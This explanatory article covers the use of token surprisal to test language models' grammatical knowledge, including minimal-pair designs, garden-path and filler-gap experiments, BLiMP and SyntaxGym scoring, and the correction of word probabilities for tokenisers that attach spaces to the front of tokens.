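# Language models as psycholinguistic subjects: what surprisal measures, what it assumes, and what it can show about a model's knowledge

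## What does it mean to treat a language model as a psycholinguistic subject?

Psycholinguistics is the experimental study of how people understand and produce language. Over the past decade, researchers have applied its methods to language models, the neural networks that predict text and underlie systems such as ChatGPT. A psychologist may show people pairs of matched sentences and time how long they spend on a particular word. A researcher who treats a language model as a psycholinguistic subject runs the model on the same kind of sentences and records the probability it assigns to that word. "Subject" here means a participant in an experiment, and implies nothing about whether the model understands what it processes.

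### From a context to a probability

A language model works on tokens. A token is the unit that the model reads and predicts, often a whole word and sometimes part of one. The context is all the text to the left of the token in question. From the context the network computes a score, z, for every token in its vocabulary, typically tens of thousands of them, and a function called softmax converts the scores into probabilities:

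P(token i | context) = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The exponential makes every value positive, and the division makes the values add up to 1. So every token in the vocabulary gets a positive probability in every context, including tokens that no competent writer would put there. This lets a researcher look up the probability of an ungrammatical word as well as a grammatical one.

When a chatbot writes, a program picks a token from this distribution, adds it to the context and runs the network again. In these experiments, the experimenter instead supplies the whole sentence and reads off the probability the model assigns to each token given the tokens before it.

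Surprisal is the negative logarithm of a token's probability given its context: S = −log₂ P(token | context). A base-2 logarithm gives surprisal in bits, and each halving of the probability adds one bit.

| Probability of the token | Surprisal |
|---|---|
| 1/2 | 1 bit |
| 1/8 | 3 bits |
| 1/1000 | about 10 bits |

A certain token would have 0 bits and an impossible one infinitely many.

Surprisal is defined with a logarithm partly for convenience. The probability of a stretch of text is the product of each token's probability given the tokens before it, and logarithms turn products into sums. If a word consists of two tokens with probabilities 1/8 and 1/2, its probability is 1/16 and its surprisal is 3 + 1 = 4 bits. Logarithms also turn equal ratios into equal differences. A fall in probability from 1/2 to 1/4 adds one bit, and so does a fall from 1/1000 to 1/2000, although the first is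 a drop of 25 percentage points and the second a drop of 0.05 percentage points.

### The experiment with people, and the experiment with a model

*Learning Syntactic Structures from String Input*, by Wilcox, Gauthier and colleagues, explains the method with the sentence "The old man the walls". Most readers first take "man" as a noun, and the second "the" then makes no sense until they go back and read "man" as a verb meaning to staff. Psycholinguists call this a garden-path sentence, one whose opening leads readers to an analysis that a later word shows to be wrong. "The old manned the walls" avoids this problem because "manned" can only be a verb.

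The two sentences form one item in two conditions. They differ only in the factor under study, here whether the verb is ambiguous, and the experimenter takes a measurement at a critical region they share, "the walls". If people read "the walls" more slowly in the first version, the earlier ambiguity is the likely cause, since those words are identical in both. One pair is weak evidence because the result could depend on a particular word, such as "man", so experimenters write a few dozen items with the same structure and different words.

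In self-paced reading, a common way to measure reading time, participants press a key to bring up each word and a computer records the time between presses. Eye-tracking gives finer detail. *When Context Misleads* (2026), for example, uses the length of the first fixation on a word, the total time on a region before the eyes first move past it, and the total time including returns. The effects are small. *Attraction Effects for Verbal Gender and Number Are Similar but Not Identical*, a self-paced reading study of Arabic with 104 participants in its first experiment, found that agreement errors slowed readers by 54 milliseconds at the verb, 127 in the next region and 59 in the one after. The largest delay came after the verb that caused it, a lag known as spillover.

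With a model, surprisal takes the place of reading time. The researcher runs the model on both versions of the sentence, sums the surprisals of the tokens in the critical region and compares the totals. A higher total for "the walls" after "The old man" than after "The old manned" corresponds to a slowdown in a human reader. A model returns essentially the same probabilities every time it processes the same context, so researchers average over variation between items, not between participants.

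It isn't obvious that such a difference has anything to do with grammar. Wilcox and colleagues give a short derivation to show why it can. Let w be the critical word, C the context, and X the property that the context already contains the main verb (that "man" is a verb). Then:

P(w | C) = P(w | X, C) · P(X | C) + P(w | not X, C) · P(not X | C)

If "man" is a noun, "the" can hardly follow it, so the second product is close to zero and drops out. Taking negative logarithms of what is left gives:

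S(w | C) ≈ −log₂ P(w | X, C) − log₂ P(X | C)

The first term depends on how likely "the" is once there is a verb. It should be about the same in both versions, since "man" and "manned" take the same objects, so subtracting one version from the other removes it. This leaves the quantity of interest, the difference in how strongly the two contexts point to a verb. But if the two versions also differ in how well the critical word fits once X holds, that difference stays in the result and could be mistaken for an effect of grammar. X is also the analyst's label, and the network need not contain any separate part that represents "verb".

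### Where the approach came from

Researchers used next-word predictions to study what networks learn about grammar before large models existed. The cognitive scientist Jeffrey Elman used small recurrent networks, which take in one word at a time and carry an internal state forward as a kind of memory. In *Finding Structure in Time*, Elman (1990) trained one on 10,000 artificial sentences of two or three words. Because the next word is rarely certain, he compared the network's output with the frequencies of all the words that could come next, and found a close match. In *Distributed Representations, Simple Recurrent Networks, and Grammatical Structure*, Elman (1991) added relative clauses. In "boys who Mary chases feed cats", the verb "feed" has to agree with "boys", although the singular words "Mary" and "chases" come between them. After "chases", the network's output favoured verbs that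 agree with "boys". Elman took this kind of success as evidence of abstract internal structure, and remarked that researchers also infer such structure in human speakers from their behaviour.

*Assessing the Ability of LSTMs to Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies* (Linzen, Dupoux and Goldberg, 2016) applied this reasoning to sentences from Wikipedia. (An LSTM, or long short-term memory network, is a recurrent network designed to retain information for longer.) Their example begins "The keys to the cabinet", and a language model passes if it gives "are" a higher probability than "is". Later papers often use a singular subject followed by a plural noun, as in "The key to the cabinets was/were". In both cases the noun nearest the verb, which linguists call an attractor, differs in number from the subject, so a model that matched the verb to the nearest noun would fail.

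Linzen and colleagues trained one network specifically to guess whether the coming verb was singular or plural, and it made errors in 0.83% of cases. The language model, which they trained only to predict the next word, had a much higher error rate of 6.78%, and it did worse than chance in the hardest cases, which had several attractors. They concluded that next-word prediction alone does not teach a network such dependencies.

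Gulordava, Bojanowski and colleagues (2018) overturned that conclusion less than two years later in *Colorless green recurrent networks dream hierarchically*. They tuned their LSTMs more carefully and made the test stricter by replacing the content words of real sentences with random words of the same grammatical type, so that meaning could no longer help. For example, "It presents the case for marriage equality and states" became "It stays the shuttle for honesty insurance and finds". Trained only to predict the next word, the Italian networks chose the right form in 92% of the original sentences and 86% of the nonsense ones, while the English networks managed 81% and 74%. The English figures rest on just 41 original sentences, but the networks also did well in Hebrew and Russian. When Gulordava and colleagues repeated the relevant 2016 experiment with their best LSTM, it outperformed the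 earlier language models. The 2016 failure was therefore partly due to the particular networks tested, and a negative result on one model is weak evidence about what its training method can achieve.

Both papers concern recurrent networks, which have since been superseded, but their test remained in use. Long-distance agreement became a standard probe of networks, as Baroni (2021) points out in *On the proper role of linguistically-oriented deep net analysis in linguistic theorizing*. *Extending Minimal Pairs with Ordinal Surprisal Curves and Entropy Across Applied Domains* (2026) describes how researchers extended the test to other constructions, up to BLiMP, a benchmark of 67,000 minimal pairs (two sentences that differ in one controlled respect, typically one grammatical and one not).

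*RNNs as psycholinguistic subjects* (Futrell, Wilcox and colleagues, 2018) introduced the name. It measured surprisal at each word rather than a choice between two verb forms, and treated surprisal as the analogue of human reading time. It tested networks on garden-path sentences and other constructions already used in studies of people. *Neural Language Models as Psycholinguistic Subjects* (Futrell, Wilcox and colleagues, 2019) used the method to test whether models keep track of unfinished clauses, and credited Linzen and colleagues with introducing the basic approach.

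### Two uses for the same numbers

Researchers use surprisal to study either language models or human readers. Those who study a model want to know which regularities of the language it has picked up from its training text. Futrell and colleagues took this approach in their 2018 experiments, and wrote that they were not interested in directly modelling human processing difficulty. Research on human readers instead uses the model to estimate how predictable each word is.

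*Revisiting Real-Time Digging-In Effects* (2026) is an example of the second kind. The researchers timed people reading garden-path sentences and computed surprisals from 16 language models, including versions of GPT-2 and Pythia. For each model, they fitted a regression from surprisal to reading time on filler sentences, the unrelated sentences that experimenters mix in with the critical ones. They then used the regression to predict reading times for the critical sentences, treating each model as one participant, and compared the predictions with the human data to test a theory about people.

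Each inquiry depends on a different linking hypothesis, an assumption about how a measured quantity relates to the property it stands for. To infer what a model has learned, researchers must assume that a difference in its probabilities reflects a grammatical generalisation and not something else, such as word frequency, but they need not assume anything about human readers. To model readers, they must assume that reading time depends on predictability and that the model's probabilities are close to readers' own expectations.

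A model can learn a grammatical rule and still predict human reading poorly. *Error-Driven Retrieval in Agreement Attraction Rarely Leads to Misinterpretation* found that agreement errors slowed readers just after the verb, but slowed them less when the sentence contained a plural attractor, such as "cabinets" in "The key to the cabinets". If a model gave "were" the same high surprisal after "The key to the cabinets" as after "The key to the cabinet", that would be good evidence that it had learned subject-verb agreement, but its surprisal would be a poor predictor of how much readers slow down.

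Critics may also be objecting to only one of the two uses. *Large Language Model probabilities cannot reliably distinguish between possible and impossible language* (2025) disputes inferring a model's grammar from its probabilities. *surprisal is Not a Theory* (2026) mainly criticizes the modelling of readers. It found that different models reach superficially similar surprisal values through very different internal computations, and it questions whether correlating those values with reading data has improved our understanding of how people process language. This objection seems much weaker against someone studying one particular model, because how that model computes its values is part of what they are studying.

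### Competence and performance

Gulordava and colleagues described their results as support for the view that networks acquire "deeper grammatical competence". In *Aspects of the Theory of Syntax* (1965), the linguist Noam Chomsky had defined competence as a speaker-hearer's knowledge of the language and performance as the use of language in concrete situations. Performance would reflect competence directly only in an idealised speaker, free of memory limits, distractions and slips. Real speech is full of false starts and changes of plan, so the linguist has to infer the underlying system of rules from it.

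Chomsky's example is a sentence that begins "the man who the boy who the students recognized pointed out". It is grammatical because the rules assign it an interpretation just as they do for simpler sentences, but it is barely acceptable because it overloads the reader's memory. Grammaticality belongs to competence and acceptability to performance. Chomsky doubted that anyone would find a reliable operational test for grammaticality, and held that researchers must check any proposed test against the intuitions of native speakers. Researchers who use surprisal as such a test must check it in the same way.

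On a modest reading, a language model's competence is whatever general regularities the trained network encodes, and its performance is what it outputs on a given task, where the task's extra demands also affect the result. A surprisal value is then an instance of performance. It has the advantage of coming from next-token prediction, the task the model learned in training, so it adds few extra demands.

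Memory makes even the modest reading difficult. In a 2018 paper, Futrell and colleagues had two LSTMs complete openings such as "The manuscript that the author who the editor", which require three verbs. Neither network could do it reliably. People also struggle, succeeding around 40 to 60% of the time, compared with nearly 100% for a single relative clause. The usual explanation is that people know the grammar but have limited memory, which is plausible because a reader with a pencil and enough time can work such a sentence out. It's less clear that the same explanation applies to an LSTM, which uses the same weights for grammar and memory. To argue that the network had the grammatical knowledge, one would need to show that it behaves correctly on a less demanding version of the task.

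How much a failure matters also depends on what the researcher wants the model for. Wilcox and colleagues, who tested OpenAI's GPT-2, consider three ways to read their results. The model can serve as a counterexample to arguments that grammar must be innate, as a demonstration that syntax can emerge in a general-purpose learner, or as a complete model of grammatical competence. The first two require only that the model succeed on the disputed constructions, but under the third, every failure counts as a wrong prediction. After openings like "The author with the senators hurt", GPT-2 gave the correct "herself" a lower surprisal than "themselves" in only 21% of items, compared with 89% for "himself". The number rule is the same for both pronouns, so a network that simply lacked the rule should not have done so well with "himself".

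## How does an experiment get from token probabilities to a verdict?

A surprisal experiment begins with a probability for every token and ends with a claim, for example that a model expects a main clause after "As the doctor studied the textbook". In between, the researcher chooses a stretch of text to measure, adds up the surprisals in it, subtracts one condition's total from another's, and either averages the differences or counts how many are in the predicted direction. The same probabilities can lead to different verdicts depending on these choices.

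### Adding up the tokens

The target span is the stretch of text that the experimenter measures, and it usually has more than one token. Its surprisal is the sum of its tokens' surprisals. This follows from the definition of conditional probability. Take a context C followed by two tokens, a and b:

P(a | C) = P(C a) / P(C)

P(b | C a) = P(C a b) / P(C a)

When we multiply the two lines, P(C a) cancels. What remains is P(C a b) / P(C), which is the probability of "a b" given C. The same cancellation works for any number of tokens, and mathematicians call the result the chain rule. Taking negative logarithms then gives the sum:

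S(t₁ … tₙ | C) = S(t₁ | C) + S(t₂ | C t₁) + … + S(tₙ | C t₁ … tₙ₋₁)

The sum doesn't assume the tokens are independent, because each token's context includes the target tokens before it. It is exact for a string of tokens but not always for a word, because token and word boundaries don't always match.

The sum also covers only the span itself, regardless of what comes next. Without its full stop, "The doctor studied the textbook" could be the start of a much longer sentence, so a researcher who wants to know whether a model expects the sentence to end there has to include the full stop in the target.

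### Whole sentences or regions

The span whose probability is compared can be as long as the sentence. *BLiMP* (Warstadt, Parrish and colleagues, 2019) counts a minimal pair as correct if the model gives the acceptable sentence a higher total probability than the unacceptable one. *A Systematic Assessment of Syntactic Generalization in Neural Language Models* (Hu, Gauthier and colleagues, 2020) compares probabilities only in a critical region.

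If two sentences begin with the same words, those words have the same surprisals in both and cancel out. A full-sentence comparison then depends on the word that differs and everything after it, and the later words can change the result. Warstadt and colleagues give the example of "The cats are numerous" and "The cats is numerous". After "The cats", a model might wrongly assign a lower surprisal to "is" (5 bits) than to "are" (6 bits). If it then assigns "numerous" 13 bits after "is" but only 9 after "are", the totals from the verb onward are 18 bits for the ungrammatical sentence and 15 for the grammatical one. The model passes the full-sentence test, perhaps only because "are numerous" is a common phrase, but it would fail a test that compared only the verbs.

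Warstadt and colleagues checked how often this happens by using both methods to score the parts of BLiMP that allow both. The methods gave similar accuracies when averaged over many constructions, but they differed for particular models and constructions. Transformer-XL, a language model from 2019, did much worse on subject-verb agreement when the score covered the whole sentence, which suggests that the irrelevant words at the end often overturned a correct preference at the verb. GPT-2, however, did better with whole-sentence scores on one class of pronoun tests.

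They kept the full-sentence rule because it covers more of the grammar. Scoring a region requires a point where the sentence becomes unacceptable, and not every contrast has a convenient one. For instance, "Which bikes is John fixing?" and "Which is John fixing bikes?" contain the same words in a different order.

Comparing full-sentence scores is only reliable if the two sentences match closely in length and vocabulary. In *Using Computational Models to Test Syntactic Learnability* (Wilcox, Futrell and Levy, 2021), an LSTM trained on Wikipedia assigned a surprisal of 59 bits to the ungrammatical "Snails died the old" and 70 bits to the grammatical "The ancient crustaceans expired". The grammatical sentence had the higher surprisal because its words are rarer.

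### Fixed context or fixed target

An experimenter who measures a region must also decide what to hold constant. In "The farmer near the clerks knows/know many people", the context stays the same and the target changes. Both probabilities come from the same distribution, so the comparison shows which form the model favours at that point. But a model might favour "knows" simply because it is the more common word. Hu and colleagues therefore pair each such comparison with one that reverses the number of both nouns, "The farmers near the clerk know/knows many people", and require the model to favour the correct verb in both. A model that always favoured "knows" would get only the first right and fail the item.

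An experiment can instead keep the target word and change the context. To test reflexive pronouns, Hu and colleagues compare "herself" after "The author next to the senators hurt" with "herself" after "The authors next to the senator hurt". Because the target is the same word in both, its general frequency can't explain a difference in its probability.

A model can pass this kind of test and still give the wrong word a higher probability than the right one. Suppose that "herself" has a probability of 1/100 after the singular subject and 1/1000 after the plural one, while "themselves" has a probability of 1/10 after both. The model passes for "herself", but after the singular subject the wrong pronoun is still ten times as likely as the right one. The fixed-target design measures only whether the context shifts a word's probability in the right direction.

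A fixed target is most useful when grammar calls for a whole phrase or clause and no single alternative word is available to compare. The experiments on unfinished sentences in the 2019 paper by Futrell and colleagues are an example.

### A worked example

"As the doctor studied the textbook" is a subordinate clause, and in English a main clause has to follow it. The first word, "As", which linguists call a subordinator, creates this requirement. A model that has learned the rule has to retain the requirement until the subordinate clause ends.

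Futrell and colleagues tested this by varying two things independently, whether the subordinator is there and whether a second clause follows. Each item therefore has four versions:

| | A second clause follows | The sentence ends |
|---|---|---|
| With "As" | As the doctor studied the textbook, the nurse walked into the office. | As the doctor studied the textbook. (ungrammatical) |
| Without "As" | The doctor studied the textbook, the nurse walked into the office. (odd) | The doctor studied the textbook. |

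The target in the left column is the second clause. In the right column it is the full stop. Here are some invented surprisals for one item:

| | Second clause | Full stop |
|---|---|---|
| With "As" | 38 bits | 6 bits |
| Without "As" | 45 bits | 2 bits |
| Difference | −7 bits | +4 bits |

The −7 is the licensing effect. One element licenses another when its presence makes the other acceptable, and here "As" makes the second clause 2⁷, or 128, times more probable. The +4 is what Futrell and colleagues call the no-matrix penalty, "matrix clause" being another term for the main clause. After "As", ending the sentence early is 2⁴, or 16, times less probable. They combine the two into a licensing interaction by subtracting the licensing effect from the penalty:

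4 − (−7) = 11 bits

In terms of probability, "As" multiplies the odds of this clause against a full stop by 2¹¹, or 2,048.

Each subtraction compares a span with the same span in another context. Comparing different spans in the same context would be meaningless. In the invented numbers, the clause has 38 bits after "As" and the full stop only 6 because the clause has more tokens and is one of millions that could have come next, not because the model predicts that the sentence will end. Those two facts about the clause hold in both rows of the table, so the subtraction removes their effect.

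The interaction also removes anything that affects both targets equally. If "As" raised the surprisal of both targets by one bit for some unrelated reason, the licensing effect would become −6 and the penalty +5, and the interaction would still be 11. But the interaction alone doesn't show how much each effect contributes. A licensing effect of −11 and a penalty of zero would also give 11, for a model that assigns a higher probability to a second clause after "As" but the same probability to ending the sentence without one.

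### What the experiment found in 2019

The results were close to that second pattern. Futrell and colleagues tested four models, all now outdated, on 23 items. Two were large LSTMs, one trained on about 800 million tokens of news and the other on about 90 million tokens of Wikipedia. The third was a recurrent neural network grammar, which builds a parse tree as it processes a sentence, and it was trained on about a million tokens of text annotated with parse trees. The fourth was a small LSTM trained on the same million tokens without the trees.

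All four models showed the licensing effect, though it was weakest in the small LSTM. Only the Wikipedia LSTM and the grammar network showed a significant penalty for stopping early.

Futrell and colleagues concluded that learning the full requirement seems to take either a lot of data or explicit syntax. The news LSTM doesn't fit this conclusion well, since it was trained on nearly nine times as much text as the Wikipedia LSTM and showed no significant penalty. The experiment can't separate the effect of the amount of text from the effects of the kind of text or of differences between the networks. A null result over 23 items also doesn't prove there is no effect.

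They then lengthened the subordinate clause by attaching phrases and relative clauses to its nouns. In the Wikipedia LSTM, the licensing interaction shrank steadily as the added material became longer and more complex. A measure in bits can show that an expectation is weakening even while it remains in the right direction.

A second experiment, with 32 items, used the same kind of design on garden-path sentences such as "When the dog scratched the vet with his new assistant took off the muzzle". A reader is likely to take "the vet" as the object of "scratched" and then be surprised by "took off". A comma after "scratched" prevents this misreading, as does replacing "scratched" with a verb like "struggled", which cannot take an object. The garden-path effect is the surprisal of "took off" without the comma minus its surprisal with the comma, and it should be smaller after "struggled" than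 after "scratched".

All four models had a higher surprisal at "took off" when the comma was missing, but only the two large LSTMs had a significantly smaller effect after intransitive verbs. So the grammar network failed this test even though it had passed both parts of the subordination test, and the news LSTM passed it even though it had shown no penalty for stopping early. A model's result on one construction is therefore a poor guide to its result on another. The verb test is also demanding, since psycholinguists have disagreed about whether people use a verb's transitivity as they read.

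### Fillers and gaps

Wilcox and colleagues applied the two-by-two design to the dependency between a filler and a gap, which can stretch over many clauses. In "I know what the lion devoured yesterday", the filler is "what", and the gap is the empty position where the object of "devoured" would normally be. A filler and a gap require each other, so "I know that the lion devoured yesterday" is ungrammatical because it has no filler, and "I know what the lion devoured the gazelle yesterday" is ungrammatical because it has no gap. The verb has to be one that requires an object, because "I know that the lion ate yesterday" is grammatical.

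The wh-effect is the surprisal of the target after "what" minus its surprisal after "that". When there is a gap, the target is "yesterday", and the effect should be negative because "what" makes a missing object more predictable. When there is no gap, the target is "the gazelle", and the effect should be positive. The experiment used 63 sentences with gaps in different positions. Both large LSTMs from the 2019 study showed the expected interaction, as did GPT-2 and GPT-3. The interaction was absent in a model that predicts each word from only the previous four. For the news LSTM, the effect at a subject gap was about 4 bits, a 16-fold change in probability.

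The effects were smaller where the gap was filled because the filler makes a gap likely somewhere, but not in any particular place. "I know what the lion devoured the gazelle" could still be completed grammatically by adding "with". Wilcox and colleagues therefore treat a strong effect at "the gazelle" as evidence that the model has learned the dependency, but don't treat a weak one as evidence that it hasn't.

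*Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026) argues further that, in the versions of these tests that Hu and colleagues use, none of the strings is ungrammatical at the moment of measurement, because everything depends on what follows. It concludes that some of these tests are unsuitable for judging the syntactic competence of models that read from left to right. This is a strong objection to a rule that fails a model on any item where the difference goes the wrong way, but a weaker one to using an average difference in bits, since a model that has learned the dependency should still shift its probabilities before the sentence becomes impossible.

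The design can include a third factor, the presence of an island, which is a structure that blocks the dependency. "I know who Alex said your friend insulted yesterday" is acceptable, but "I know who Alex said whether your friend insulted yesterday" is not, because "whether" turns the clause into an island. If a model has learned this, the wh-effects should shrink inside the island, so the test compares the interaction with and without an island. Wilcox and colleagues found a significant reduction in 24 of 28 combinations of model and island type.

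The wh-effects could shrink simply because the models lose track of earlier words in complicated sentences. To check, the researchers tested whether a gender expectation persisted across the same structures, with "her friends" still more expected than "his friends" after "The actress said whether they insulted". For the "whether" islands, the wh-effects shrank in all four neural networks but the gender expectation did not, so a general loss of memory is an unlikely explanation in this case.

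### From differences to scores

A researcher who wants to compare many models on many constructions needs a score. Hu and colleagues assembled 34 test suites, most of them from earlier studies, and similar suites are now available on the SyntaxGym website. A suite typically has 20 to 30 items in four conditions and a list of inequalities that the surprisals should satisfy. An item counts as correct only if every inequality holds, and the model's score is the percentage of correct items.

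To pass the subordination suite, a model must make the full stop less probable and the second clause more probable when the first clause begins with "As" or a similar word. A model that shows only the second effect would fail. The garden-path suites have three conditions. Each of two cues must lower the surprisal of the disambiguating verb, and one cue must help less when the other is present. Random guessing scores about 25% across the suites, compared with 50% on a simple minimal pair.

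BLiMP is less strict but has more sentence pairs. A program generated them in sets of 1,000, from templates and a vocabulary of more than 3,000 words. The sentences in a pair have the same number of vocabulary entries and differ in at most one of them or in their order, as in "Many girls insulted themselves" and "Many girls insulted herself". This close matching makes the full-sentence rule workable.

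The templates sometimes produce implausible sentences, such as "Sam ran around some glaciers". Warstadt and colleagues argue that this does little harm because both sentences in a pair are equally implausible. *Evaluating Neural Language Models as Cognitive Models of Language Acquisition* (2023) adds that the sentences often have little structural variety. A thousand pairs from one template are therefore weaker evidence than a thousand independently written ones. SyntaxGym's weakness is its small number of items. With 25 items, a single item moves the score by 4 percentage points, so small improvements are hard to detect.

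Scores reported under the same benchmark name may also be calculated differently. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), a large comparison of models, scored BLiMP by log-probability per token instead of total log-probability, the original measure. Suppose the acceptable sentence has three tokens and a total surprisal of 30 bits, while the unacceptable one has four tokens and 36 bits. The model is right by the total, but wrong per token, because the acceptable sentence averages 10 bits and the unacceptable one 9. BLiMP's matching doesn't rule this out, because two vocabulary entries can break into different numbers of tokens. *BLiMP-RO* (2026), which introduces a Romanian benchmark, also warns that adjustments for length and word frequency can change the results.

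### What a right-or-wrong score leaves out

Wilcox and colleagues reported differences in bits because very unequal results can get the same score. A model that gives the grammatical continuation a probability of 0.5001 and the ungrammatical one 0.4999 gets full credit for a difference of less than a thousandth of a bit.

Real results can be nearly as uneven. In another of the 2019 experiments, Futrell and colleagues used sentences like "The woman brought the sandwich from the kitchen tripped on the carpet", where "tripped" shows that "brought" was not the main verb. All four models had a significant garden-path effect, but it was 3.6 bits in the Wikipedia LSTM and 0.3 bits in the small LSTM. The misleading opening made "tripped" about 12 times less probable for the Wikipedia model and about 1.2 times less probable for the small one.

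An effect can also be small but very consistent, which an average in bits would not show on its own. In *Learning Syntactic Structures from String Input*, Wilcox and colleagues ran the subordination test on GPT-2. The model gave the full stop a higher surprisal after a subordinator in 95.7% of items, and was right about the second clause in all of them. Yet the average penalty at the full stop was so small that it is hard to see on their chart.

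In *A Targeted Assessment of Incremental Processing in Neural Language Models and Humans*, Wilcox, Vani and Levy (2021) compared the two kinds of measure directly, with people as the reference. They had people read sentences from 16 of Hu and colleagues' suites in a Maze task. At each step, the participant has to choose the correct next word from two candidates while a computer times the response. Thirty people responded to each item. The researchers then counted how often the average response was slower in the ungrammatical version, which gives people a score on the same scale as the models.

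By this count, people and models were about equal, but the count doesn't measure the sizes of the effects. To compare those, the researchers used a regression to estimate how many milliseconds each bit of surprisal adds to a response, and multiplied the models' surprisal differences by that figure. The predicted slowdowns were shorter than the human ones by an average of 95 milliseconds for GPT-2 and 126 for the news LSTM, with the other two models in between.

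How much of the gap is due to the models themselves is less certain, because its size also depends on the conversion from bits to milliseconds. The regression gave 12 milliseconds per bit for GPT-2 but only 0.5 for the news LSTM, so even a 20-bit difference would predict a slowdown of just 10 milliseconds for the LSTM. With a rate that low, a model's predicted slowdowns will be smaller than people's whatever its surprisals are. The safer conclusion is that equal accuracy doesn't imply equal sensitivity.

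Accuracy is still useful because people and models can be compared on it without any conversion, and because one item with an enormous difference can dominate an average but not an accuracy score. Accuracy and the average difference fail in different ways, so it makes sense to report both.

### Do the tests still separate models?

When BLiMP appeared, models' scores on it differed widely. GPT-2 scored 81.5%, an LSTM 69.8%, and a model that used only the previous four words 61.2%. Individual people agreed with the intended answer 88.6% of the time. On islands, GPT-2 scored 70.6% and people scored 84.9%. On the SyntaxGym suites, the best neural network in Hu and colleagues' comparison scored more than twice as high as the worst.

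The strongest current models have much less room for improvement on English minimal pairs. Tang and Qu (2026), in *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models*, asked Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-6 Luna to choose the more natural sentence in each of 348 BLiMP pairs. The majority answer differed from the intended one on only 1.7% of pairs. Asking models a question can give different results from comparing surprisals, so this figure isn't a BLiMP score in the original sense. It does suggest that researchers can learn little more about the grammar of such models from the benchmark.

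Part of what remains is error in the benchmark. On 5.5% of the same pairs, no more than half of the human judges chose the intended sentence. For example, the judges split evenly between "James is pleasant to flee from" and "James is apt to flee from". A model that scores close to 100% agrees with the benchmark's labels more closely than English speakers do, so a further gain at that level may not mean better grammar.

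Tang and Qu also scored ten open models, with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, by total log-probability on BLiMP and on a similar benchmark for Quebec French. Among the pairs that most human judges supported, the open models were 18.9 percentage points less accurate on those where Gemini, rating each sentence separately, did not rate the intended sentence higher. Removing every pair that Gemini had flagged raised the open models' accuracy by 5.6 points but hardly changed their ranking. Benchmark builders who use a language model to clean their data therefore risk deleting valid items that would have exposed a weakness.

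Other work also finds differences among models of this size or smaller. *Gated Tree Cross-Attention for Checkpoint-Compatible Syntax Injection in Decoder-Only LLMs* (2026) raised the BLiMP accuracy of Qwen-2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B with extra training that included information about sentence structure. *Beyond Static and Linear* (2026) uses BLiMP to test small research models, which score well below large ones.

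The choice of benchmark also affects the result. *GiLT* (2026), which adds grammatical graphs to a transformer, reports a gain over its baseline of 0.6 points on BLiMP and 7.6 points on the suites from Hu and colleagues. The suites' stricter criteria may detect something that whole-sentence comparisons miss, but each suite has so few items that a gain of this size needs confirmation on other materials.

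The widest differences between models are now in languages other than English. *QFrBLiMP* (2025), the Quebec French benchmark, found that accuracy still rises with model size towards the human level. *BLiMPPI* (2026) tests models in many languages on words like "ever" and "any", which normally need a negative or similar context. On its Dutch pairs, six models scored from 68.7% to 95.8%. In Icelandic, Gemma 27B scored 93.6% and EuroLLM 9B scored 6.4%.

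There are only 47 Icelandic pairs, but a score of 6.4% can't come from guessing, which would give about 50%. EuroLLM gave the wrong sentence a higher probability in almost every pair, so something other than the intended rule was consistently determining the result. The same model scored 67.8% on the Icelandic part of MultiBLiMP, another multilingual set of minimal pairs.

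## When do summed token surprisals give the wrong value for a word?

Most experiments need the surprisal of a word, but the sum of its tokens' surprisals can be off by several bits, mainly because of how tokenisers handle spaces.

### Spaces inside tokens

A tokeniser cuts text into tokens before the model reads it. Developers usually build its vocabulary with byte-pair encoding, a compression method that starts from single characters and repeatedly merges the most frequent neighbouring pair into a new token. A common word ends up as one token and a rare word as several. Only frequency decides the merges, so the pieces often have no linguistic meaning. GPT-2 cuts the beginning of "Predictive" into "P" and "redict", as Kiegeland, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues (2026) note in *On the Proper Treatment of Units in Surprisal Theory*.

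The tokens also have to record where the spaces were, so that a program can turn them back into text. A separate token for every space would make the token sequence much longer, so most vocabularies attach the space to a neighbouring piece of text. The GPT models, Pythia and Mistral attach it to the front. A token with a space, such as "_mark" (the underscore stands for the space), begins a new word, and one without a space, such as "er", continues the current word.

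Pimentel and Meister (2024) explain in *How to Compute the Probability of a Word* why the position of the space matters. If the space came at the end of a word, the word's last token would show that the word was over, but with the space in front, only the next token shows this. After "_mark", the word could still be "marker" or "marked".

### The cost of ending a word

Compare "I was a mat in France" with "I was a matron in France", and suppose the tokeniser splits "matron" into "_mat" and "ron". Suppose also, with invented numbers, that a model gives "_mat" a probability of 0.02 after "I was a", and then gives "ron" a probability of 0.9. Multiplying the token probabilities gives 0.02 for "mat" and 0.02 × 0.9 = 0.018 for "matron", so "mat" looks slightly more probable. But the 0.02 is the probability of the token "_mat", and 90% of it comes from cases where the word continues as "matron".

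Word probabilities calculated this way can add up to more than 1. Pimentel and Meister use a toy vocabulary with six tokens that begin words ("a", "an", "mark", "saw", "She" and "the") and four that continue them ("er", "tion", "ing" and "ed"). Each of the first six is also a complete word, and where a new word has to start, their probabilities already add up to 1. Adding the probabilities of "marker" and "marked" takes the total above 1.

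The surprisal of a word's ending is counted toward the next word. In "I was a mat in France", the token "_in" gets a low probability partly because the model gave a high probability to "ron", to complete "matron", although "in" is an ordinary continuation once the word "mat" is complete.

### The correction

Pimentel and Meister derived a correction in 2024, and Byung-Doh Oh and William Schuler independently found essentially the same one. Let T(C) be the product of all the token probabilities up to the end of the context C, and let B(C) be the probability that the next token starts a new word or ends the text. The probability that a text begins with the complete words in C is T(C) · B(C). If the word w follows, the probability is T(C w) · B(C w). Dividing the second by the first gives the probability of w:

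P(w | C) = [T(C w) / T(C)] · [B(C w) / B(C)]

The first bracket is the usual product of token probabilities. The second multiplies that product by the probability that a new word starts after the target, and divides it by the probability that one starts before the target. The division is needed because we already know that the previous word has ended. The correction needs no extra run of the model, which already supplies a probability for every token at every position. The researcher only has to add up the probabilities of the tokens that begin with a space.

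In the example, suppose a new word is certain to start after "a" and after "matron", and any token other than "ron" after "_mat" starts a new word. B is then 0.1 after "mat". Suppose also that "_in" has probability 0.03 after "_mat", and that another word is certain to follow "in".

| | Summed tokens | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| "mat" | 0.02 (5.6 bits) | 0.002 (9.0 bits) |
| "matron" | 0.018 (5.8 bits) | 0.018 (5.8 bits) |
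| "in" after "mat" | 0.03 (5.1 bits) | 0.3 (1.7 bits) |
| "mat in" | 10.7 bits | 10.7 bits |

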